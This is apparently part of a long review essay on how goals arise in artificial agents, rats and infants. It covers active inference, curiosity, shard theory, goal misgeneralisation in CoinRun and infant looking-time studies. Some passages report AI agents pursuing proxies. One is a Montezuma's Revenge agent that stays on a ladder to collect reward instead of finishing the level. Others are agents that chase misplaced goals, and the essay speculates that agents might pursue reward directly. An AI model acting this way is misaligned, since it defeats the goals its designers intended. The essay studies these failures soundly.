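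The sticker then stayed at position 3 for another 20,000 random steps. After that, the agent still reached for a sticker at position 1, but no longer reached consistently for one at position 3. By then, it had seen its hand at position 4 and the sticker at 3 about 4,000 times in 30,000 steps, so the surprise of that observation was only 2.0. Covering the sticker would lower surprise from 2.0 to 1.6, whereas before the extra steps it would have lowered it from 9.2. This change in behavior is the best evidence that experience set the agent's target, because the program and the sticker were the same and only the agent's history had changed.

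### How spontaneous was the reaching?

In the second version, the arm has a grid of 80 by 30 touch sensors and the hand moves smoothly. The agent uses neural networks to learn for itself how its movements change what it feels. After 2,000 episodes of training, the researchers attached a sticker to the arm. The hand moved to the sticker, stayed there and eventually removed it, even when the hand had not been touching the arm beforehand. A sticker and a hand both produce a single point of touch, so the agent must have combined touch with its sense of where its hand was to tell them apart.

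Kim and colleagues tested eight trained agents in eight environments each, for a total of 64 runs. Expected free energy fell as the hand reached the sticker and was lowest once the sticker was gone. They report how much this measure varied across the runs, but not how many runs ended with the sticker removed. To illustrate the movement, they chose a run that showed the reaching clearly.

They call the reaching spontaneous, and nobody told the agent to touch stickers or rewarded it for doing so. But about half of the training episodes included a sticker at a random place on the arm, and the agent used all of them to learn which actions reduce expected free energy. By the time of the test, it had had about a thousand episodes to learn how to respond to a sticker.

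The researchers also influenced what the agent found familiar. If the self-prior had learned from everything the agent felt, stickers would have appeared in half of its data. The researchers instead selected data in which about 5% of episodes had a sticker, to match their assumption that infants rarely have stickers on their bodies. They also made a sticker disappear once the hand had covered it for ten steps in a row, which gave the agent a way to permanently restore its usual sensations. The simpler version is more convincing on this point because its agent had no practice with stickers during its 10,000 random steps, although it started out knowing what one would feel like.

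Kim and colleagues defend their description with a distinction from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who classify motivation by who sets the standard. A robot that tries to keep its battery at 50% calculates its own reward, but someone else chose the 50%, so its motivation is extrinsic. The self-prior counts as intrinsic because the standard comes from the agent's own experience. Experience does seem to determine which sensations the agent tries to restore, but the designers chose the principle that familiar sensations are worth restoring, just as they might have chosen the 50%. Experience alone therefore did not produce the goal. This is not a serious problem if the theory is meant to explain babies, since evolution could have given them the same principle.

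### Curiosity and invented goals

An agent that only restored familiar sensations would have little reason to try anything new, yet babies try new things all the time. Many researchers have therefore built agents that seek novelty. The simplest kind gets an internal reward whenever its predictions are wrong. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of virtual zebrafish, explains that such an agent can get stuck on things that are impossible to predict. For example, a robot built this way might watch television static indefinitely.

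Oudeyer and others avoid this by rewarding learning progress, meaning improvement in what the agent can predict or control. Watching static then brings no reward because the agent never gets better at predicting it. Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and colleagues have applied this idea to goals. They call an agent autotelic if it can learn to represent, generate, select and achieve its own goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes two functions that such agents use. One represents a goal as numbers, such as the coordinates where a ball should end up on a table, and the other measures how close the agent has come to achieving it.

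Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its attempts to roll a ball to a nearby spot, never gets it onto a high shelf, and has improved from 20% to 40% at reaching the far corner. If the robot seeks learning progress, it will practise reaching the far corner. It chose that goal itself, in the sense that no designer specified it. But designers usually decide what kinds of goals the robot can represent, and they chose learning progress as the thing to seek. The robot will also stop practising once it has mastered the far corner, so it never valued having the ball there for long. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that methods like these reduce designers' control over what counts as success, but that no agent yet has standards that arise from its own organization.

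Curiosity can also help an agent learn much faster when its goals come entirely from someone else. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cone". The robots practised 60 of the 180 possible commands. They got a reward for carrying out the command, and most also got one for actions that taught them something. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%.

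The designers decided what each command meant. To "watch" an object, for example, a robot had to face it from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row. In another experiment they swapped two commands, so that a robot told to watch the magenta pillar was rewarded for going near the green pole. The robots succeeded at the swapped commands 51% of the time on average, and individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Those that learned the swap did what the reward required, even though the words had meant something different elsewhere.

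An agent can also pursue something as a means without anyone having made it a goal. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents that try only to keep their future actions as varied as possible. The agents lived on a small grid with food in two opposite corners, and could no longer move if they ran out of energy. They looked for food because an agent that cannot move cannot vary its future actions. An active inference agent in the same world, given a low preference for running out of energy, mostly stayed near one food source.

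With so many possible drives, it is hard to know which ones real animals have. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a later paper on fruit flies, points out that researchers usually judge drives by how well artificial agents with them perform on tasks, and proposes also checking them against animal behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest their theory could explain why premature babies stay curled up more stably when a snug boundary surrounds them, since this resembles the womb. But they are interpreting a result that was already known.

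A stricter test would be to take away something a baby had grown used to. Suppose someone removes the sticker at position 3 after the simulated infant has spent 20,000 steps with it. Feeling nothing with its hand at position 4 then has a surprise of 2.7, while touching position 3 has a surprise of 1.6. The model therefore predicts that the infant will tend to keep its hand where the sticker used to be. An infant driven by curiosity might investigate the bare patch but would have no lasting reason to stay there.

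### Playing Pong without a reward

Some active inference researchers make a stronger claim, that their theory explains intentional behaviour and reinforcement learning does not. One inspiration was an experiment described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. The experimenters connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong, so that electrical signals indicated the ball's position and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Nobody knows what would act as a reward for a dish of neurons, so the experimenters instead gave them unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. Within minutes, the neurons began to produce short rallies.

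In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation. Their agent learned that missing the ball led to unpredictable input, which has high expected free energy, so it began to avoid missing. After about a minute of simulated time, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider and shallower court, where it had to move the paddle earlier, it never managed more than four.

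The researchers stress that the agent never received a reward. But the goal of hitting the ball was theirs, and they chose to follow each miss with noise, which acted as a punishment. If the noise had followed hits instead, the same agent should have learned to miss.

Friston and colleagues divide behaviour into three kinds. They call behaviour reactive if the agent responds to the present without anticipating what its actions will lead to, as a thermostat does. They also classify model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. Behaviour is sentient if the agent chooses actions by predicting what it will sense, and intentional if it plans to reach a particular state of the world. The simulated Pong player was sentient in this sense, which does not imply that it felt anything.

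The intentional agent has a goal state and a way of planning backwards from it. It finds every state from which it could reach the goal in one step, then every state from which it could reach one of those, and so on until it arrives at its present state. It avoids any action that leads to a dead end. With ball hits as its goal, the agent played fluently on the harder court within three minutes. Another test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between pegs to reach a target arrangement. An agent that merely preferred the look of the target could not solve problems that needed five or more moves, while the agent that planned backwards solved all 100 problems.

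This is an impressive way to pursue a goal, but it does not explain how an agent gets one. For Pong, Friston and colleagues "simply specified the intended states", which they compare to telling a child what is expected of her. They mention that an agent could learn its intended states, but leave that for later work. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of *Flexible intentions*, another active inference model, whose agent switches between intentions that its designers defined.

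The labels "sentient" and "intentional" are also confusing. By Friston and colleagues' definition, a baby could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the world and any way to specify a goal state. Kim's agent has preferences about sensations, so they would count it as sentient, although Kim and colleagues present it as a model of early intentional behaviour. The commentary *refinement of active inference agency ontology* sensibly recommends ignoring the labels and looking at what each system does. Both agents act on goals, because they compare the likely results of their actions with something they prefer, but neither needs an intention in Bratman's sense. Kim and colleagues write that their agent "maintained a coherent intention" because it accepted extra touches on the way to the sticker, but an agent that recalculated the best plan at every step would do the same.

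### Left alone on an island

Agents built on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can form much more varied goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. Each copy had some blocks, a rock and a ring, and controlled a body that could climb, throw and carry things. The instructions did not mention any task. The agents built towers and ran experiments on how objects fall. One spelled out its name in blocks and tried bowling with the rock. Another surrounded a monument with eight blocks and decided to hop all the way around it without touching the ground.

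Nobody had suggested the hopping challenge, but a file in the agents' workspace described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. The researchers also ran five agents without this file, though these still used a model that had learned from human text. In a similar project, *TerraLingua* (2026), the standard prompt describes agents as having "no set goal", but lists exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting as things they might do.

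Kim's agent began with no preferences among its 40 observations, so we can trace its later preferences to particular experiences. This is harder with a language model that takes up bowling on an island, because it was trained on text about bowling and people who enjoy it, and its interest may come from that text.

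## How does training on reward produce goals?

Babies like sugar but have no interest in money, which many adults work hard to get. Rigoli calls sugar an innate incentive, because evolution made it attractive, and money an acquired one. People may at first want money only for what it buys. To explain how they could come to want it for its own sake, we need a process that gives value to something neutral and preserves that value even when the thing no longer leads to anything else.

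### Working for a light

After a light has come on many times just before a rat gets food, the rat will repeatedly press a lever that turns on the light, even though the lever never delivers food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule in 1972 for how the light gains value. Each time the light appears, its value changes from V to

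V + α(R − V),

where R is the value of the food that follows and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the food is worth 10, α is 0.3 and the light starts at zero, the first three pairings give

0 + 0.3 × (10 − 0) = 3

3 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 5.1

5.1 + 0.3 × (10 − 5.1) = 6.57.

The steps get smaller because the rat has less left to learn, and the value approaches 10. If the light then appears without food, R is zero and the value drops to about 4.6.

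The light's value, like the stored number for pressing a lever, stays the same if the food later turns disgusting. So the rule predicts that a rat could keep wanting the light after it stops wanting the food. A rat that wanted the light only as a sign of food should lose interest at once.

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (2005), Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues taught rats that a cue came before sugar solution, then used lithium chloride to turn them against the sugar. The researchers then gave the rats a lever that produced the cue, and the rats still learned to press it. The pressing can't have been an old habit, because the rats learned it after the sugar had lost its value. A second team reported supporting results in 2008.

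Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end. The experiment shows that the cue's value no longer depended on the sugar, but it is less clear that the rats pressed in order to get the cue. If the rats were model-free learners, a cue worth 6.57 would raise the stored value of pressing just as food would, and they would press more without expecting any particular outcome. Experimenters could test this by making the cue itself unpleasant after the rats had learned to press, then checking whether the rats pressed less before meeting the cue again.

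In an older experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli infers that the light was partly a means to food and partly an end, while the tone, which had never appeared with food, was only an end. But Rescorla measured the animals' learned reactions to the cues, such as salivation. Nobody has checked whether animals will work for a tone like this after the food has lost its value.

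Cues can also become unpleasant. Rats avoid pressing a lever if it produces a cue that used to come before an electric shock.

### Why treat a means as an end?

Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to value more than basic ends such as food and safety because treating everything else as a means would require too much planning. A chess player cannot trace every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, and hunting was probably no easier for our ancestors. If something leads to good outcomes in most situations, an animal can avoid a lot of calculation by simply seeking it. Computer scientists similarly break tasks into subgoals, but a program drops a subgoal that no longer serves the final goal, while an animal continues to value an end it has acquired.

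That pull can keep an agent from finishing its task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function also gave some reward for states from which success was likely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, but the agent could collect the reward for being at the top of the ladder again and again, so it stayed there indefinitely. Rats have some protection against this because they gradually stop working for a cue that is never followed by food.

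People pursue abstract ends as well as concrete ones such as a light or a ladder. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and who has come to value all three. The person's brain might then extract what these have in common, "respecting tradition", and the person might pursue that in situations where nobody has ever rewarded it. Rigoli stresses that this is untested speculation. The three examples would also fit "pleasing older people", and the person might not discover which they valued until the two conflicted.

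### A baby and a pouch of juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who study how to give AI systems acceptable goals, proposed a broader account called shard theory in 2022. They begin by observing that a baby's brain learns the concept of a juice pouch from experience, so its genes cannot specify where in the brain that concept will form or wire it directly to a feeling of desire. But genes can build a much cruder circuit that gives a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar.

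In one example, a baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and take a sip. The reward strengthens whatever computations in the baby's brain led to it, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it". *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research, suggests that this process could be crude, and that the brain might strengthen everything that became active in the 30 seconds before the reward. This would also strengthen some irrelevant activity, but that activity would not lead to reward reliably enough to last.

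At this stage the baby has only habits. Later it learns to keep track of things it cannot see. One day it knows there is juice behind it, happens to turn round, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward also strengthens turning round when the baby knows there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby has a collection of tendencies that draw on its knowledge of the world and favour plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this collection a shard. By the definitions used here, the baby has moved from habit towards goal-directed action.

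A person has many shards, and each is most active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why someone might avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A shopper with one fixed set of preferences could walk down the aisle and not buy anything. On their account, seeing the sweets activates a shard that makes the shopper more likely to buy them, so other shards lead the shopper to avoid the aisle.

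They also argue that the baby comes to value juice, not the reward that juice triggers in its brain. Thoughts about juice grew stronger because they helped bring about the reward, but the baby had no thoughts about its reward circuit to strengthen. If someone offered to stimulate that circuit with a wire once the baby had grown up, the adult could foresee drinking less juice with the wire in place, so the juice shard would favour refusing.

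Critics object that values are partly heritable. Twin studies find genetic influence even on political attitudes. Genes also affect how the cortex is wired, which Pope and Turner had assumed starts out largely random at the local level. Pope and Turner reply that genes can influence what people learn to value without encoding the values themselves, for instance by changing how parts of the brain learn. One of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variation. This answers the objection, but it also means heritability does little to test the theory. The rats that wanted salt water the first time they were short of salt are harder to explain, because no past reward had taught them to want it. Defenders of the theory have conceded that this counts against it.

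Another objection is that people often reason their way to a goal. Someone on a diet may want the juice and refuse it, and may have got the idea of dieting from a book. Pope and Turner accept that they left out moral reflection and learning from other people. The overview tries to explain reflection as bargaining between a person's shards to reach a rule that suits them all. But it has no good explanation of how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes years afterwards and without any new reward.

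It is also hard to say what would refute the theory. Its proponents suggest testing its assumptions, since a person's values depend on a long history of rewards that nobody has recorded. They insist that the theory does exclude some claims, such as that tall sunflowers make people timid, because it is hard to think of rewards that would have taught people this. But most people would doubt that claim without the theory, and when a reader asked how romantic jealousy forms, the answer was speculative. The overview says the attempt is "probably not going to pan out", but considers the rival theories no better supported.

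The theory predicts that a learner may come to value whatever regularly accompanied reward during training, even if the trainer meant to reward something else. Researchers can test this on artificial agents because they control the agents' entire history.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw only the screen, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

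The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

An agent can often collect the coin without having it as a goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A program that just moved right, jumping at random, collected it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from pursuing the coin.

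Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right.

Their agents had two parts, an actor that chooses movements and a critic that helps train the actor by estimating future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and did not noticeably differ between screens with and without a coin. So the critic had come to favour the wall and the actor moving right, although the reward was for the coin. This makes it doubtful that the agent as a whole had one goal.

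The agent may also have had no goal in the sense used here. A rule such as "move right and jump over anything in the way" would produce the same behaviour without any expectation about an outcome. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how probable a path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a mechanical rule. In a small grid maze, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading to where the target used to be came from a goal-pursuing agent. The probability was about 7% for a path from a program that had memorized one route and got stuck after being moved to a new starting point. Like Dennett's definition, this method treats a goal as whatever best predicts behaviour. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers did not apply it to CoinRun.

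### Which goal does an agent learn?

One remedy is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

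*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is somewhere else in one training level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average. Training that maximizes average reward therefore does little to change the agent's behavior. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's worst regret across levels, where regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have got in a level and the reward it did get. Running right has a regret of up to 10 in the unusual level, so training would concentrate on that level, however rare it is. The paper proves that an agent that comes close enough to this objective will not misgeneralize in this way.

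Sometimes two features always appear together in training, and the outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a much larger study, found that agents' preferences usually followed shape instead, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest. Both teams trained networks on images with the same learning method, so whether colour or shape matters more probably depends on the particular colours and shapes.

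Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Of these, 96 learned to reach one object and then trained on another. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in the other pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time. The agents' preferences about unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, although training had not required this.

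The agents' first goals also affected what they learned later. To explain this, Brown and Young built a model inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the total reaches a target, say 10. An agent trained on a red cross values red and the cross shape at 5 each. If it then trains on a red ring, the object is already worth 5 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 5 between the two features, so red rises to 7.5 and the ring shape to only 2.5. If the first object had been a blue cross, red and the ring shape would each have ended up at 5.

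This matches three of Brown and Young's observations. The agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, they valued a feature more if both goals had it, and they learned to value the new feature less when the goals shared a feature. The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. After the researchers fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably had only a modest effect. The researchers used only one type of network and trained each agent only once.

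An agent can also keep pursuing a means well after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so getting more keys always helped. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures showing the keys it already carried. The keys resemble the cue that Parkinson's rats worked for, but the agent may have valued keys for themselves or may just have had a habit of approaching them.

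### Plans inside a network

Researchers can look inside an agent to find out whether it represents outcomes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must get four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no planning module or model of the game, but they let it process each position several times before moving.

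For each square of the board, the network keeps sets of 32 numbers that change as it plays. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these numbers what would happen at that square. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto the square later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would be pushed off it, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what they were predicting.

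Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route would not work. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate. Versions of the network saved earlier in training showed that it began to solve more puzzles with extra time at about the stage when the researchers could read its routes well with the probes.

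A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the numbers inside the network. They designed puzzles in which the network would normally take a short route rather than a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player solved the puzzle by walking the long way 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer of the network they changed. Changing a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most 34% of the time on average. So the network's choice of moves depends on its plans.

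In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban network of the same type and found where it stores its plans. They divided its internal signals into 59 that seemed to hold routes and 37 that did not. Erasing what the 59 carried from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also found connections that encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a transition function. When they strengthened these connections, a network trained on boards 10 squares wide solved one 40 squares wide. They found similar structures in four other networks.

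This blurs the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, because model-free training produced a network that predicts the results of its moves and uses the predictions to choose. The network's design may have helped, since its internal numbers are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but it is still unclear how common such planning is.

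### Wanting the coin or wanting the reward

Reward can shape an agent's behaviour without the agent representing an outcome it acts to bring about, or wanting reward itself. Reward clearly shaped the CoinRun agent, which would not have learned to run right without it. The evidence that the Sokoban network represents outcomes is much stronger, because changing its plans made it solve the puzzle by another route. But those interventions did not test whether it would stop pushing boxes onto targets if that became worthless.

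Neither experiment is evidence that an agent wanted reward. The CoinRun agent ran past a coin that was still worth 10 points, but an agent that wanted reward and believed it came from reaching the end of the level would do the same. A better reason to doubt that the agent wanted reward is that it saw only the screen. The reward changed the network's settings during training, but the network could never see and pursue it. The critic did learn to estimate future reward, but the actor ran past the place where that estimate was highest.

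The evidence from animals is harder to interpret. In experiments, rats that could stimulate certain parts of their own brains by pressing a lever kept pressing until they were exhausted, and ignored food and water. This doesn't necessarily refute Pope and Turner's claim that reward teaches us to want juice and not reward, because the rats had already felt the stimulation, which could have trained them to press like any other reward. The adult in Pope and Turner's example has never tried the wire and can foresee what it would do. The overview of shard theory makes a similar point about heroin, which many people avoid because they expect that taking it would make them care less about everything else.

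Some critics reply that an agent able to reason about its own learning could work out what reward is and start to pursue it directly. Researchers could test this by offering an agent a choice between the usual outcome without the reward and the reward without the usual outcome. The agent would have to know which option was which, so the test would not work on the CoinRun agent.

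## How do infants come to see other people's actions as aimed at goals?

The learners described so far relied on their own movements, sensations and rewards. A child can also learn from what other people do, but to adopt someone's goal, the child first has to work out what it is. A hand that reaches out and closes on a ball also moves to the left, casts a shadow and perhaps knocks over a cup. During their first year, infants seem to pick out the ball as the goal of the reach. Because they cannot say so, researchers infer this from how long the infants look at things.

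### Looking time as evidence

An experimenter shows an infant the same event again and again until the infant gets bored, often until looking time has dropped to half its starting level. Psychologists call this habituation. The infant then sees two new events, each changed from the old one in a different way. Infants tend to look longer at what they find new or unexpected, so the event they look at longer shows which change mattered to them.

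Amanda Woodward used this method in a 1998 experiment, which *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Then the toys swapped places. In one test event the hand reached left as before, but this time for the bear, and in the other it reached right for the ball. The infants looked longer when it reached for the bear, even though that movement was familiar. This suggests that they had seen the hand as reaching for the ball rather than as reaching left.

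Another possible explanation is that the infants had got used to seeing a hand on a ball, and a hand on a bear was a new combination. However, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reports that Woodward's infants attributed goals to animate actors but not to inanimate objects. Later studies found that infants showed the same looking pattern when a box seemed to move by itself. Infants might still pay more attention to whatever a hand or a self-moving box touches, so this experiment alone is not conclusive.

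Novelty does not explain where infants looked longer in an experiment that György Gergely and colleagues published in 1995. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely describes how 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the infants had habituated, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump over empty space or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which they had already seen many times, and showed no renewed interest in the straight path, which was new.

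To check whether infants just like watching jumps, the researchers showed another group the same jumping circle with the barrier behind it, where it blocked nothing. These infants saw just as many jumps, but in the test they looked equally long at both paths. They apparently had no reason to expect the circle to take the sensible route, since it had never done so before.

In later animations the researchers hid part of the scene. In one, a large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a gap between two obstacles and left the screen. The large ball was too big for the gap, so it went round the obstacles before it too disappeared. Gergely reports that one-year-olds could work out the unseen goal from the incomplete action. If they saw the action and the goal, they could also infer a hidden obstacle to explain a detour.

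### Do infants think about minds?

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain these results with what they call the teleological stance. The infant relates an action, the state it leads to, and the physical constraints of the situation, and assumes that the action reaches its goal by the most efficient route. The infant can then work out any one of the three from the other two. For example, the circle should jump if a barrier is in its way and go straight if there is none.

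On this account the goal is a future state of the world, so the infant does not have to suppose that the circle wants anything, or even that it has a mind. That makes the account simple, but efficiency alone cannot explain Woodward's result, because the hand could reach either toy directly. Her infants also had to expect the hand to keep going for the same toy.

Infants seem to tie this expectation to a particular person. In a 2007 study by Jennifer Buresh and Woodward, infants of 9 and 13 months looked longer when an actor reached for a toy she had previously passed over. When the test used a different actor, they showed no expectation about which toy she would take. This looks more like crediting someone with a preference, although an infant could respond this way by remembering what each person tends to approach.

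The philosopher Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, looks for a position between identifying outcomes and attributing full intentions. In one of the studies she discusses, an adult failed to hand over a toy, either because she was unwilling or because she was unable to, for instance because it slipped from her hands. From about nine months, infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult, though they didn't get the toy in either case. To attribute an intention in Bratman's sense, an infant would have to understand that the intention should fit with the adult's other plans and beliefs. Brozzo proposes that infants attribute "proto-intentions", which have to meet such requirements only within the situation at hand. This would explain the infants' impatience, but their responses to the jumping circle can be explained without even proto-intentions.

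In *Imitation and Other Minds*, Meltzoff (2005) proposes that infants understand other people by drawing on their own experience. His "like me" account begins at birth, when babies can already match some movements they see with movements of their own. As they grow, they learn which mental states accompany their actions. An infant who strains for an out-of-reach toy experiences wanting it together with the effort and the facial expression. When the infant later sees someone else straining in the same way, the infant projects the same state onto that person.

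Meltzoff supports this with evidence that infants notice when someone acts as they do. He had two adults respond to an infant at the same moment, one by copying the infant's action and the other by doing something different. The infants looked longer and smiled more at the adult who copied them, so they were responding to the copying and not only to the timing. From about nine months, infants also tested the copier by freezing or moving suddenly while they watched for a reaction. This shows that infants can recognize when someone's actions match their own, but not that they use the match to discover what the other person wants. Other researchers also doubt that newborns imitate at all, and without newborn imitation Meltzoff's account would lose its starting point. A circle without arms or a face also has little in common with a baby, so to explain why infants see its movements as aimed at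 goals, Meltzoff's supporters would have to say that infants first understand people and then extend this understanding to shapes that move in similar ways.

Associative accounts use only learned links between seeing and doing, like those in ideomotor theory. After a baby has often watched its own hand grasp a toy, seeing anyone's hand close on a toy could activate the baby's own grasping movement and an expectation of what follows. Such links would produce cells like the mirror neurons found in monkeys, which are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees the action performed. The baby would need no concept of a goal. Gergely recalls arguing with AI researchers who said that their neural networks could reproduce his results without such a concept.

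These accounts differ about what an infant must have done before it can see that an action has a goal. If infants understand other people's actions through their own, they should have trouble seeing the goal of a kind of action they have never performed. If they start out expecting actions to be efficient, they might see the goal without having performed the action. If they rely on learned links, practice should help most with actions and objects that closely resemble those they practised with. Researchers can test these predictions with three-month-olds, most of whom cannot yet reach for and grasp a toy.

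### Velcro mittens

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants’ perception of others’ actions*, gave 30 three-month-olds mittens with Velcro on the palms. A ball and a small teddy bear, also covered in Velcro, stuck to the mittens when the babies swiped at them. Half the babies used the mittens for 200 seconds and then watched Woodward's experiment, in which the actor wore a similar mitten. The other half watched first and used the mittens afterwards.

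Of the 15 babies who used the mittens first, 11 looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when she reached to the other place. Only 4 of the 15 who watched first did so. Among the babies who used the mittens first, those who had spent more time touching a toy while looking at it tended to show a bigger difference in looking time (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent only looking at the toys did not predict this difference. Because the researchers assigned babies to the groups at random, this is much better evidence that acting helps than the older finding that infants who are good at an action tend to understand it in others. But the groups were small, and another 17 babies cried too much to finish.

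Watching first did not make the babies any better at using the mittens. Sommerville and colleagues point out that this is only weak evidence that seeing an action doesn't influence doing it, because the actor only grasped the toy and never moved it.

They also suggested that the babies might have learned only that mittens make toys move, which they could have learned just as well by watching. *Learning from their own actions*, by Gerson and Woodward, tested this with 30 babies who used the mittens and 30 who watched someone else use them. Using the mittens had an effect that watching did not. In a second experiment, the benefit disappeared when the toys changed between the training and the test. This fits an associative account fairly well, since a new toy should not matter to a baby who had understood what grasping is for. *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions*, also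 by Gerson and Woodward, again found a benefit of using the mittens.

Sticky mittens may not teach babies to reach, although the literature calls their use "reaching training". *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 studies and found only weak support for the idea that they do. In the original 2002 study, babies who had trained for two weeks made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies. In a later study, reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% of the time with sticky mittens and from 5% to 12% with observation, so the group that improved more had also started well ahead. One team found that babies reached more after practising without stickiness.

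The effect on how babies see other people's actions is better supported, and van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples that show it. In one, four-month-olds who had used the mittens showed a stronger brain response to a hand reaching towards an object than to one reaching away. Without training, this difference usually appears between five and six months, about when infants start to reach. It is odd that the training reliably changes how babies see reaching when it hardly changes how they reach. They may benefit from seeing their own movements have an effect rather than from any gain in skill.

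### Which comes first?

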